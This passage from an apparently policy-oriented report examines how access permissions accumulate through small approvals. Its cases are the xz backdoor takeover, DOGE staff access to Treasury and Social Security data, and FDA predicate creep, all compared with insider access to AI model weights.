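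The measure most relevant to concentration is a cut in the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. Larkfield's engineers reached the weights through an automated account, so removing such accounts can close off routes that a list of employees wouldn't reveal. But Anthropic didn't say how many accounts had access before or after the cut, and having fewer accounts is safer against insiders only if the people who keep access still need someone else's agreement to use it. The August report lists two-party approval for access to weights among ten security controls. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether two-party approval has exceptions.

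## How one contributor gained control of the xz software project

Outsiders can't trace who approved the exemptions at Anthropic, but they can trace most of the steps a stranger took to gain control of xz, a file-compression tool that nearly every Linux system includes. Xz is open source, so anyone can read its code and propose changes, but a maintainer decides which to accept. Lasse Collin had maintained it since 2009, unpaid and mostly alone.

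In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending patches, which are proposed edits to the code. By early 2024, Jia Tan could publish new versions of xz without Collin, and published two that contained a backdoor, hidden code that would have let its maker run commands on many Linux servers without logging in. According to Mastronardi's *Half a Second* (2026), a book about the case, nobody has identified the person behind the name. There may have been several people, since the list of authors included with XZ Utils now mentions "the team behind him".

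### How Jia Tan's authority grew

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) dates most of the steps from the project's mailing list and code history. Collin later checked Jia Tan's changes one by one and published his notes on Tukaani, the project's website. The notes correct the timeline in one important place.

Collin first accepted a patch from Jia Tan in February 2022. It added a minor safety check. Cox found nothing wrong with the early patches even in hindsight. They earned Jia Tan a reputation but no new permissions, because Collin still decided what went into the code.

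In May 2022, Collin told the mailing list that his "resources are too limited" and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. By 30 December, Jia Tan was using commit rights, which let a person change the shared code on their own. But Collin still built the packages that Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora download, so a harmful change would reach them only if he failed to notice it.

Around the same time, the project moved its main copy of the code from Collin's server to GitHub, a code-hosting site, apparently to make xz more visible and reduce traffic to the server. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, say that Jia Tan created and therefore owned the project's GitHub organisation, the shared account that holds its code. Cox says that Jia Tan joined the organisation in October 2022, which suggests that someone else had created it. The difference matters because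 an owner can normally decide who else gets access.

Jia Tan gained release rights in stages. Cox credits Jia Tan with building version 5.4.2 in March 2023, but according to Collin's notes, Jia Tan only signed that version of the code, while Collin built and signed the package himself. From version 5.4.3 onwards, Jia Tan signed the code and also built and signed the package. By then Collin was handing over much of the project's routine work. Gaining release rights added the most to Jia Tan's effective permissions, because Jia Tan could now publish a package that differed from the code everyone could read.

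Jia Tan also took over as xz's contact for OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that automatically tests open-source software for errors. In March 2023, Jia Tan asked Google to replace Collin's address with Jia Tan's. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Collin approved the request and confirmed that Jia Tan was a co-maintainer.

This looked like a change to where some emails went, but Google's software also used the contact list to decide whose requests to trust. In July, Jia Tan asked Google to stop testing a feature that the backdoor later relied on. Because Jia Tan was a listed contact with a history of contributions, the software labelled the request "ready to merge". Google quickly accepted it. Cox thinks the request could have been innocent on its own. A Google engineer quoted by Lins and colleagues said that developers are free to choose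 which parts of their project the service tests.

Finally, in January 2024, Jia Tan moved the xz web page to GitHub, apparently to make it easier to edit. Collin probably agreed to the move, since Cox presumes Collin created the record pointing xz.tukaani.org to the new page. Jia Tan could then change what visitors to that address read.

The table applies the smallest sufficient group, the fewest people who can carry out an action together, to publishing a release of xz.

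| Step | Who agreed | Smallest sufficient group | Smallest group without Collin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Jia Tan | Not applicable | 1 | None |
| Accepted patches, from February 2022 | Collin | 1 | None |
| Commit rights, by December 2022 | Collin | 1 | None |
| Release rights, in stages from March 2023 | Collin | 1 | 1, from version 5.4.3 |
| Contact for automated tests, March 2023 | Collin and Google | 1 | No effect |
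| Project web page, January 2024 | Probably Collin | 1 | No effect |

The usual measure stays at 1 throughout because Collin could always publish alone. It misses the takeover completely, and only the last column shows that Jia Tan no longer needed him. (If Jia Tan owned the GitHub organisation, the technical ability to post a release there may date from December 2022, though distributions would still have expected Collin's signature.)

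Like changes D and E at Larkfield, the test contact and the web page mattered even though they don't affect either number. They gave Jia Tan influence over what the tests covered and what the public saw.

Access to the project spread from one person to two, but it stayed concentrated because either could act alone. Software developers usually welcome a second maintainer because a project that depends on one person can collapse if that person stops working on it. Someone worried about that risk would have considered most of these steps an improvement.

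### Pressure on the maintainer

While Collin was deciding how much to hand over, people with no known history in the project were complaining about him. In April 2022, someone called Jigar Kumar objected that a patch from Jia Tan was still waiting, although Collin had already accepted four others. In June, Kumar wrote, "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer."

Collin replied that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do and xz was an unpaid hobby. About two weeks later, someone called Dennis Ens offered sympathy and then asked why Collin didn't hand over part of the project. On 29 June, Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

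Cox thinks these accounts were probably fakes created to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control, partly because many of the email addresses never appeared anywhere else online. That seems likely, but the evidence is circumstantial, and Przymus and Durieux found no direct links between the accounts. Collin had mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, before the harshest messages arrived, so the pressure may have hurried a decision he was already leaning towards.

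Collin and Jia Tan also worked together off the mailing list, in conversations outsiders can't read. Collin's notes on the code give some idea of how Jia Tan behaved. They describe two minor technical disputes in which Jia Tan wanted something Collin didn't, and Collin eventually "gave in" both times.

Most of Jia Tan's work was useful, or at least harmless. *Everything I know about the XZ backdoor* (Boehs, 2024) reproduces a count of 276 commits, or recorded changes to the code, under Jia Tan's email address. Przymus and Durieux report that only eight commits were malicious, all from 2024. A reviewer who examined every change in 2022 and 2023 would have had good reason to trust Jia Tan more over time.

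### Rights held in separate systems

If Collin had checked his own server in March 2024, he would have correctly found that nobody else had access to it. In a statement after the attack, Collin, who goes by Larhzu on GitHub, explained that Jia Tan only had access to things hosted on GitHub, including the project's web page (Larhzu, 2024).

GitHub's settings would have shown more, but they would not have shown that the project's email address, which was on Collin's own domain, forwarded messages to both maintainers. Google kept the list of test contacts. Linux distributions decided whether to accept a package that Jia Tan had signed. Each of these records could have been accurate without showing how much Jia Tan could do.

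Some of Jia Tan's rights also depended on links between systems. The web page's address was on Collin's domain, but Jia Tan controlled the page itself. Google's software relied on a contact list that Collin had helped to change, and he may not have known that the change would make Google more likely to accept Jia Tan's requests. Nobody was responsible for checking what Jia Tan could do in each system, which was the only way to find all this.

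Another transfer was under way when the attack came to light. On 20 March 2024, Collin proposed naming Jia Tan as a second maintainer of the xz code in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The proposal listed Jia Tan as its reviewer.

Even experts couldn't tell what Jia Tan controlled. On the day of the disclosure, Liguori (2024) warned other engineers that Jia Tan could easily alter older releases on the project's main site, but Collin's statement contradicts this. Kees Cook, a kernel developer, couldn't tell whether the attacker controlled the project's whole domain or just had Jia Tan's credentials, so he asked colleagues not to take code from either maintainer.

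Outsiders still don't know exactly when Jia Tan received commit rights, because the public could see the changes to the code but not the change in permissions that allowed them. They infer the date from Jia Tan's first merge, which Cox puts at 30 December 2022 and Boehs at 7 January 2023.

Removing Jia Tan also took several actions. GitHub suspended both maintainers' accounts, which locked Collin out of the project's main copy until 2 April. Collin stopped the email forwarding and deleted the record that led visitors to Jia Tan's page. He still had the code on his own server because he had never given Jia Tan access to that server.

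### How a slow login led to the discovery

Jia Tan published the first version with the backdoor on 24 February 2024 and the second on 9 March, then pressed Linux distributions to adopt them. Accounts with little or no history did the same. The distributions' staff had to accept the new versions before the code could reach people's computers. But they didn't know about the backdoor, and approval adds little protection when the approver doesn't know what a change contains.

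Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was running speed tests when he noticed that failed logins were using a surprising amount of computing power. He remembered an odd error from some automated tests a few weeks earlier and traced both problems to xz. In his public warning of 29 March, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he reported that a login attempt took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and added that he was not a security researcher. In a post that Boehs quotes, he said the discovery had "required a lot of coincidences".

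By then, the backdoor had reached mostly test versions of Linux distributions, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used it. People noticed a side effect, as with the deleted jobs on Anthropic's cluster. If the backdoor had run faster and caused no errors, it might well have reached the distributions' main releases.

### Whether a second signature would have helped

Xz did not require a second person to approve a release. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) suggests requiring two signatures out of three, with the keys held by, for example, the maintainer, someone from a Linux distribution and an outside auditor. Under that rule, the smallest group able to approve a release would have grown from one keyholder to two, and Jia Tan would have had to steal another key or get a package past another keyholder's inspection.

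Collin's experience with version 5.4.5 gives some reason to think this could work. He noticed that the package had the wrong file permissions and questioned Jia Tan, who wouldn't admit to a simple mistake. Collin compared the package with one he had built himself, found nothing else wrong and let the release go ahead. Comparing the first backdoored version in the same way would probably have revealed an altered file, though he might have blamed a difference between his tools and Jia Tan's.

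Requiring a second signature would have offered little protection if the attackers had also controlled the second signer. If the complaining accounts were fakes, the people behind Jia Tan could have invented another person for the role. Anyone working out the smallest sufficient group therefore has to count independent people, which is hard when contributors never meet. Tukaani still describes xz as mostly a one-person project, now with a supporting maintainer, so Collin can probably still publish a release alone.

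### Limits of the comparison with an AI company

Collin knew that he was giving Jia Tan a lot of authority and intended to share the project. His mistake was mainly about who Jia Tan was, and better records of permissions wouldn't have corrected it. At Larkfield, by contrast, nobody ever considered whether three engineers should be able to copy the weights on their own.

An AI company has better ways to avoid that mistake. It knows who its employees are and can take them to court. Lins and colleagues consider this protection rather weak, because a malicious employee can act in ways that could have an innocent explanation. Collin lacked even this protection. A company can also pay people to review changes and can order its teams to hand over their permission lists, whereas Collin was an exhausted volunteer with no authority over Google or Debian.

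The xz case also provides little evidence of how often authority builds up by accident, since Jia Tan probably planned much of the sequence. Planning helped the attacker choose what to request and when. But the requests succeeded because an honest contributor could have made almost all of them, and a series of honest requests could have given someone the same permissions.

The restricted action was also different, because anyone could already copy the xz code and the danger came from someone changing it. Linux distributions could go back to an older version within days, but an AI company can't undo the copying of its weights.

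## How DOGE staff gained access to US government data systems

The officials who guard US government databases have superiors, unlike Lasse Collin, whom nobody could order to give Jia Tan more control over xz. In early 2025, the officials' superiors wanted a few new staff to get access quickly.

On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to modernise federal technology and cut waste. The order required agencies to set up their own DOGE teams and give DOGE full and prompt access to all unclassified records and systems, as far as the law allowed. Lawsuits and audits followed, so the public can read sworn accounts of who got access and how.

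### Conditions for using the Treasury's payment systems

The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service makes about 88% of federal payments, worth more than $6 trillion a year. Two members of the Treasury's DOGE team, Thomas Krause and Marko Elez, worked on its systems. Joseph Gioeli, a career official who oversaw the bureau's technology, described the arrangements under oath in *Affidavit of Joseph Gioeli* (Gioeli, 2025).

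The team planned to spend four to six weeks studying how payments worked and looking for ways to reduce fraud. It asked for the source code, applications and databases of all the bureau's payment and accounting systems. Gioeli wrote that the bureau had never given one person access to so much. Staff at the bureau and the Treasury listed the risks, which included insider threats and disruption to payments, and set conditions:

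- Only Elez would have direct access, and only through a bureau laptop that recorded his activity and blocked USB drives and cloud storage.
- He could read the live databases but not change them, and would do so at quiet times.
- He would get copies of the source code in a separate area. He could edit the copies but couldn't put his edits into the live systems.
- No Treasury data could leave the laptop, and the team would confirm at the end that it had destroyed any copies.

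The bureau's system managers and security officers had to approve a separate access request for each system. *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, found that the bureau followed this procedure for Elez, but it doesn't name the approvers.

The bureau was less careful about its other requirements. Elez never signed its security rules, because security officials assumed that anyone with a bureau laptop had already done so. He also didn't complete his security training, since the bureau allowed 60 days for it and he left before the deadline. GAO checked 14 controls and found that the bureau had fully implemented only five.

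The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service’s Sensitive Payment Systems’ Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026) was milder, finding that staff had followed the access procedures for 19 of 20 users. But the exception appears to have been Elez, who had the widest access, so the overall result isn't very reassuring. In July 2026, a letter to the Treasury Secretary published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) called the access itself improper. GAO had criticized only the controls around the access, not the decision to grant it.

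### The mistaken permission to change data

Agencies send payments to the bureau through the Secure Payment System, where one person enters a payment and a second certifies it. On 31 January, an administrator mistakenly gave Elez's account permission to change data in the system's database as well as read it.

According to GAO, someone using the account could then have altered payment amounts. The two-person rule applies to people who use the system in the normal way, but someone who edits the database directly may not need a second person. Because of the mistake, altering a payment may have required only one person instead of two, although later checks might have caught the change.

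The inspector general attributed this to human error, but GAO gives a fuller explanation. The requester had changed the request several times between "read-only" and "read/write", and the last version before approval specified read/write. An administrator who followed that version would have granted the access Elez got. Checking his permission against the original plan would have revealed the mistake, but checking it against the request might not have. GAO recommended that the bureau verify that people receive the level of access that was approved, but that check works only if the approval is clear.

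The accounts disagree about whether Elez logged in before staff corrected the mistake. Gioeli told the court that Elez used the database on 5 February, in a supervised session, while he had permission to change it, and that staff noticed the next morning. GAO and the inspector general say that staff corrected the error on 1 February, four days before Elez could log in. Their dates are probably right, because GAO checked the account's logs and Gioeli was relying on a preliminary review. The bureau had therefore apparently given a court the wrong dates for a permission it had been watching closely. Neither account suggests that Elez changed anything.

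Elez resigned on 6 February. Fortune's *A 25-year-old staffer with Elon Musk’s DOGE was accidentally given permission* (2025) reports that he left after being linked to a social media account that had shared racist posts. His access ended that day because he resigned, not because of a review.

### Access without an account

Krause had "over the shoulder" access to the payment systems, meaning he had no account but could ask bureau staff to open any system and show him specific data. The logs don't record this under his name, so the bureau can't list what he saw. An auditor reading the permission lists would also have missed his access, which covered every payment system as long as staff did what he asked. Before he left in June 2025, he also took on the duties of the fiscal assistant secretary, who oversees the bureau. That would have made his requests harder to refuse.

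In January, Krause asked a bureau employee for a spreadsheet of payments by USAID, the foreign aid agency. It contained the names of more than 350 people and the amounts they had received. Krause sent it to Elez, who emailed it on 30 January to two DOGE staff at another agency, with the password in the same email. Elez didn't yet have access to any payment database.

Under the plan, data was supposed to stay on the laptop. But the bureau had set up its software mainly to catch personal data going to people outside the government, and the email went through. Staff found the email only when they examined the laptop after Elez left. Officials considered the disclosure low risk because the file had no Social Security numbers or addresses.

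### Access to Social Security records

The Social Security Administration (SSA) holds bank details, medical histories and tax information on nearly everyone in the United States. *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, 2026) describes how DOGE staff asked for "unprecedented" access, including to records that identified people. A standoff followed, career officials resigned, and a new acting head then granted the access.

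The agency's DOGE team had eleven members. On 12 March 2025, the chief information officer gave a court a list of the systems they could use. In January 2026, the government admitted in a notice that the list had omitted several items, including personnel records and additional parts of the agency's main data warehouse. A lawyer for the people challenging the access forwarded the notice to the appeals court (Swift, 2026).

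Two of the omissions are particularly relevant to effective permissions. Six members shared a workspace where they could exchange data they had separate permissions to use. If one member could read bank details and another could read medical records, sharing them there could give each member both kinds of data, even though neither had permission to open the other's database. Two members also had a charting tool that could connect to other sources of personal data. The notice doesn't show that anyone used the workspace or the tool to get data they weren't supposed to have.

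On 20 March, the court temporarily barred the team from personal records. The agency cut off access at about noon on 24 March, but one member had searched a master file of Social Security numbers that morning. Two days later, the agency gave a member access to ten sets of tables containing personal data. It withdrew that access a week later, and the member never used it.

On 9 April, another member got a call-centre profile that the agency also used for ordinary call statistics. The profile gave the member access to personal records until 11 June, and the agency doesn't know whether the member looked at any. The grant could easily have been an honest mistake, because someone who needed the statistics would have had good reason to ask for the profile.

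According to the notice, team members also shared data through Cloudflare for ten days in March, although the agency hadn't approved that outside company for storing its data. The agency can't tell what they shared or whether the data is still on Cloudflare's servers.

One member also bypassed the agency's normal procedures and signed a data agreement with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in some states. Bisignano (2026), who became commissioner in May 2025, told the Senate that an extensive search had found no evidence that data reached the group. He identified the signer as the acting chief information officer but did not make clear whether the signer held that post when signing the agreement. If so, a member of the team was also in charge of the agency's computer systems, similar to how Larkfield's evaluation lead confirmed their own permissions after change E.

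Whistleblowers have made more serious allegations. Office of Rep. Larson's *Trump administration admits DOGE accessed personal Social Security data* (2026) recounts an earlier claim that DOGE members had obtained one of the government's most protected databases. The agency denied the claim, and the administration did not confirm it in the January notice, though it admitted to other sharing. Law & Crime reports that in March 2026 the challengers told the court about a second allegation, that a former DOGE member had said he took Social Security data to a new job. One appeals judge cautioned in April that the second allegation was unsubstantiated and still under investigation.

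### The grants in order

| Date in 2025 | Grant | Approver | Effective permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | Treasury: "over the shoulder" access for Krause | Bureau officials | See data from any payment system, if staff opened it for him |
| 28 January | Treasury: copies of source code for three systems, for Elez | The bureau, under the agreed plan | Read and edit the copies, but not the live code |
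| 31 January | Treasury: main payment-processing database, for Elez | System managers and security officers | Read, copy and print payment data, including personal data |
| 31 January to 1 February | Treasury: Secure Payment System database, for Elez | System managers and security officers; an administrator set the level | Change payment data, though Elez couldn't yet log in; read-only afterwards |
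| 3 February | Treasury: central accounting system, for Elez | System managers and security officers | Read payment data without personal details |
| By 12 March | SSA: access for the DOGE team | The new acting head | Read identifiable personal records |
| By 12 March | SSA: further systems missing from the list given to the court | Not named | Exchange data within the team and possibly reach other sources |
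| 26 March to 2 April | SSA: ten sets of tables, for one member | Not named | Search personal data, despite the court's order |
| 9 April to 11 June | SSA: call-centre profile, for one member | Not named | View personal data, despite the court's order |

The Treasury rows use GAO's dates. Gioeli said that Elez's database access began on 3 February and that staff never set up his access to the accounting system.

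### Arguments for and against the access

The government argued that DOGE staff needed the records to modernise the agencies' technology and find fraud and waste. The Privacy Act allows agencies to share records with their own employees who need them for their work, and the members of the Social Security team were agency employees. In a separate opinion in the appeal, Judge Richardson wrote that the team had the same privacy and ethics training as other staff, and the same access as dozens of other employees. The government also argued that people who accept other employees reading their records aren't harmed when DOGE staff read them. At the Treasury, Gioeli knew of no bureau policy that kept political appointees out of the payment systems.

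There were real problems to find in those systems. The inspector general discovered that the bureau's international payment system had never checked payments against the government's list of debtors since it began in 2004. In two months of payments for three agencies, more than 13,000 payments, totalling over $18 million, went to people with recorded debts. (Not all of that money was recoverable.)

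Three organisations of workers and retirees challenged the access to Social Security data. They argued that giving DOGE staff identifiable records was unlawful even if nobody misused them, because the government hadn't shown why the team needed them. Anonymised data might have been enough for much of the work. Bloomberg Government's *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions* (2025) quotes Judge King as finding "no need for such access", which he thought was greater than all but the most trusted staff had. Richardson's and King's descriptions are compatible, since a few dozen people are a small part of a large agency.

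The appeals court illustrated the challengers' view with the example of a psychiatrist who gives a patient's private journal to the office janitor. On that view, the patient has suffered a real harm even though the psychiatrist and the janitor work in the same office.

Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether DOGE staff needed the access, and the debtor checks offer some support to each side. The fault in those checks had lasted 20 years under ordinary oversight, which helps the case for bringing in new people. But the inspector general measured the fault by asking the bureau to run a comparison, without giving one person access to every system.

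### Courts as outside reviewers

A judge can block access that an agency's leaders want to grant, which a reviewer inside the agency usually can't do. A court kept the Treasury's DOGE team out of the payment systems from 8 February to 11 April 2025, then allowed access under conditions. In the Social Security case, Judge Ellen Hollander followed her March order with a longer-lasting injunction on 17 April. According to MeriTalk, the injunction allowed trained and vetted staff to use anonymised data.

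Court orders can have gaps, like any other access rule. One order in February 2025 allowed Elez "read only" access to payment records. Notes on the Crises' *Afternoon of Day Seven of the Trump-Musk Treasury Payments Crisis of 2025* (2025) pointed out that the order restricted access to records but didn't mention code, so the government could have argued that he was allowed to edit the programs that handle them. The bureau's own conditions stopped him from changing the live code, but the bureau could have relaxed those conditions.

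The Supreme Court suspended the Social Security injunction in June 2025, letting the agency give the DOGE team access while the case continued. Vladeck's *Bonus 203* quotes a dissenting justice who doubted that the public interest favoured "unfettered access" before the government had established its right to it. Delay harms the government if its case is good, but a later ruling can't undo what staff have already learned from the data.

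On 10 April 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit voted nine to six to cancel the injunction. Six of the nine judges in the majority thought the Supreme Court had effectively settled the question. The other three reasoned that the challengers hadn't shown irreparable harm, because a court could later award damages or order a small group of employees to destroy the data.

In a similar DOGE case, a panel of the same court had made emergency orders harder to get. It had reasoned that challengers with a 75% chance of winning each of five independent issues have only about a 24% chance of winning all five. The full court told judges not to multiply probabilities like this.

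Before the April ruling, the government admitted that it didn't know what data its staff had shared through Cloudflare, which makes an order to destroy every copy less reassuring. The judges called the corrections "alarming" but decided the appeal on the evidence available when Hollander issued the injunction, including the agency's incomplete list of systems. An outside reviewer of an AI developer would have the same problem if it relied on the company's account of who had access and couldn't inspect the systems and logs.

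Hollander then allowed the challengers to demand evidence from the government. The Social Security Administration objected that it no longer had a DOGE team, so there was nothing left to decide (*Defendants' Motion to Rescind or Stay the Court's April 14 Order*, 2026). Hollander rejected the motion on 26 June (*Order*, 2026).

Challengers have since won a clearer victory against another agency, the Office of Personnel Management, which had disclosed millions of federal employees' records to DOGE. On 20 October, a federal court in New York ruled the disclosure unlawful, Trujillo (2026) reports in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*. The judge said government lawyers "barely defend" the access, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Judge*. The ruling doesn't decide the Treasury or Social Security cases, and the court left the remedy for later. The challengers still want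 DOGE staff to delete any copies they have, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026).

### Small approvals or pressure from the top

The Treasury case only partly fits the pattern of small approvals adding up. Several officials approved separate requests, each with conditions, and one person ended up with very broad access. But the plan had covered all the payment systems from the start, and Gioeli wrote that the leadership was "fully aware of the risks". Elez got into fewer systems than the plan allowed. Nobody seems to have decided on the permission to change data or the email to another agency, and both happened within a few days.

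Pressure probably explains more. CBPP's *“DOGE” Access to Treasury Payment Systems Raises Serious Risks* cites reports from late January that senior civil servants were resisting DOGE's requests. We can't tell from an approved request whether the approver felt free to refuse. The executive order had largely settled whether DOGE would get access, so the bureau's staff worked on making that access safer, and they seem to have done so conscientiously. A defender of the order would say that elected leaders are supposed to direct civil servants, and that officials who block a lawful instruction exceed their authority.

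The Social Security case hardly fits the pattern, because the main grant of access was large and came after a change of leadership. It is closer to what Davidson and colleagues worry about, a leader who demands access and gets it. The later grants, such as the call-centre profile, look more like ordinary drift, but they added little to what the team had already had.

This kind of pressure also affects how a company should count its approvers. Suppose that copying a model's weights requires three people's agreement, but the chief executive can replace anyone who refuses. Formally, the smallest group that can approve the copying is still three people, but the chief executive only needs to find three who will agree. For a more realistic count, the company would have to ask which approvers could refuse without losing their positions.

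Comparing the access rules with their previous version or with a baseline would not reveal that the approvers had been replaced, because the rules can stay the same. Someone would also have to track who holds the approving posts and why the previous holders left. At the Social Security Administration, the resignations became public, and federal privacy law gave outsiders a way to sue. It is much less clear who could sue an AI developer for replacing the people who guard its weights.

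## How medical-device rules add up small changes

In the DOGE cases, courts reviewed access that officials had already granted. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, and it also has to decide how much a maker can change a device before the device needs another review. The FDA has dealt with this problem since 1976 and uses both kinds of comparison. A maker can bring a new device to market by comparing it with an earlier one, which may have reached the market the same way. But a maker that modifies its own device should compare it with the version the FDA last cleared.

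### Clearance by comparison with an earlier device

In 1976, Congress sorted medical devices into three classes by risk. It intended the riskiest class to go through premarket approval, in which a maker submits evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device is safe and works. Most devices of moderate risk take an easier route called 510(k). The maker only has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, but their technology can differ if the difference raises no new questions about safety or effectiveness.

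Hines, Lurie and colleagues (2010) report in *Left to Their Own Devices* that the average 510(k) review took 54 days in 2006, compared with 283 for premarket approval. Only 10–15% of 510(k) submissions contained any clinical data.

O'Reilly (2019), who helped draft the 1976 law, writes in *Left to Our Own Devices, What Did We Get Wrong?* that the drafters meant substantial equivalence to be a "temporary bridge" between new devices and those already on the market. It is still in use fifty years later. Congress also let some high-risk devices use the 510(k) route until the FDA decided how to handle each type, and at the end of 2012 the FDA still hadn't decided on 19 types.

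A cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next one, so small differences can build up. Critics call this "predicate creep". Hines and colleagues give an example with just three devices. In 1995, the FDA cleared a test for illegal drugs that used a computer program to interpret samples. That test became the predicate for software that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders, which in turn became the predicate for a test that identifies where a cancer started. All three compare samples with a database, but a mistake about where a cancer started has very different consequences from a mistake in a drug test.

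Suppose reviewers compare each new device with the previous one and accept any difference up to d. After n clearances, the newest device can differ from the first by as much as n × d, even though no reviewer accepted a difference larger than d. These comparisons catch every gain only if reviewers record even the smallest difference, and a reviewer looking for substantial equivalence is allowed to ignore small ones.

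### The ancestry of a hip implant

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) uses FDA documents to trace a much longer chain. It ended with the DePuy ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study.

DePuy's application, reproduced in Innolitics' *DePuy ASR XL Modular Acetabular Cup System*, listed seven predicates and made the change sound minor: "A modification is simply being made to add additional cup sizes." The FDA had already cleared metal balls 39 to 55 mm across, and the new ones were 57 to 63 mm.

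Those predicates had predicates of their own, and Ardaugh and colleagues counted 95 devices over more than five decades, including 52 cups and 15 balls or connecting sleeves. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) quotes their account that the chain began with three metal hip implants from before 1976. Manufacturers had dropped all three long before 2008 because patients who received them needed repeat surgery much more often than patients with other hip implants.

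Ardaugh and colleagues also found what they call a "split predicate". The implant's surface, its metal-on-metal joint and its large ball each resembled something in an earlier device, but no earlier device combined all three. A reviewer who matches each feature to a different predecessor may never consider how the features work together, which is close to what went wrong at Larkfield.

In September 2008, two months after the clearance, Australia's joint registry reported that patients with the implant needed repeat surgery at a high rate. In 2010, the registry for England and Wales found that about 13% of them needed it within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year. By then, about 93,000 patients had received an ASR hip of some kind, according to *Living with a recalled implant*.

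The five-year figure must come from patients who received the implant before the 2008 clearance. ASR hips had been on sale since 2003, so evidence from patients in other countries was building up before the FDA decided that the new sizes were equivalent to the old ones. Ardaugh and colleagues think a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, but premarket approval might not have produced a good trial. Redberg told UCSF (2013) that even this stricter process doesn't always include randomised trials.

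Using the three original hips as a baseline wouldn't have helped much either, because they were bad. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (Institute of Medicine, 2011) points out that nobody had systematically assessed the devices on sale before 1976. A fixed reference version is useful only if someone examined it properly before approving it. Anthropic's first filter settings, which already exempted the contractors, would have been an equally poor baseline.

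### Changes to a maker's own device

When a manufacturer modifies a device that the FDA has already cleared, it must submit a new 510(k) if the modification "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change to the intended use. It can make smaller changes without asking the FDA, but must keep records of them.

The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) recommends that makers who change several things at once assess each change separately and then all of them together. If they make changes over time, they should compare the device each time with the most recently cleared version. They should submit a new 510(k) once the cumulative effect is large enough to need one, even if the latest change is minor.

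The new submission should also describe earlier changes that didn't need clearance, if they concern features that a first application would have covered. The FDA would expect to hear about a changed warning on the label, for instance, but not about a new resistor on a circuit board.

A maker that changes a device to make it significantly safer will probably also need a new clearance, because the rule covers changes with a large effect in either direction.

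The maker decides for itself whether it has reached the threshold, although FDA investigators can ask for its records. The guidance is a nonbinding interpretation of a binding regulation. Industry strongly opposed an earlier attempt to update the guidance, in 2011, arguing that the number of submissions would grow exponentially. The law firm Sidley (2017) reports that Congress took the unusual step of withdrawing that draft by law.

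To see how the cumulative rule works, imagine a heated pad that keeps patients warm during surgery. Its surface reaches at most 40.0 °C in the version the FDA cleared. The maker's safety engineers treat a rise of 1 °C or more as a significant change in the risk of burns. (The guidance doesn't set numbers like this, and a real assessment would cover many risks.)

| Change | Highest temperature | Rise over previous version | Rise over last cleared version | Rise over first version |
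|---|---|---|---|---|
| New heating wire | 40.4 °C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Thinner cover | 40.8 °C | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Faster controller | 41.2 °C | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| *The FDA clears the 41.2 °C version* | | | | |
| Softer padding | 41.6 °C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Comparing each version only with the one before it never shows a rise of more than 0.4 °C, so it would never prompt a new submission. The FDA's method prompts one at the third change, which may surprise the engineers who designed the faster controller, since their part adds no more heat than the wire did.

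The last row shows a limitation. Once the FDA clears the hotter pad, that pad becomes the new reference version, and the maker can add almost another degree before it needs clearance again. This is still much better than a step comparison, because somebody outside the company has to consider the whole accumulated change before the reference moves. But a reviewer who accepts one degree each time could eventually allow a pad far hotter than 40 °C.

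### When a company finds that its changes have added up

The cumulative rule works only if companies act on it. In 2015, the medical technology company Becton, Dickinson (BD) bought the Alaris line of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids to hospital patients. In 2016, its regulatory experts concluded that years of software changes together required a new clearance. *In the Matter of Becton, Dickinson and Company* (2024), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what happened next.

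BD started preparing a submission, but found it didn't have the necessary data, including information about how the software had changed over time. Producing the data would have delayed new features, so in 2017 BD applied for clearance of some of those features alone. The FDA asked about the earlier changes and why BD hadn't submitted them. BD couldn't answer in time and withdrew the application in 2018, without telling the FDA what BD's experts had concluded two years earlier. Apart from a short pause, it kept selling the pumps until early 2020.

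The experts had made the right kind of comparison and reached a clear answer, but managers worried about competitors decided what to do with it. The order also describes a business unit with a history of avoiding the FDA and little respect for its own regulatory experts. BD agreed to pay a $175 million penalty (SEC, 2024) for misleading investors, not for the unreviewed changes. According to MedTech Dive, BD neither admitted nor denied the findings, and the FDA cleared an updated pump in 2023.

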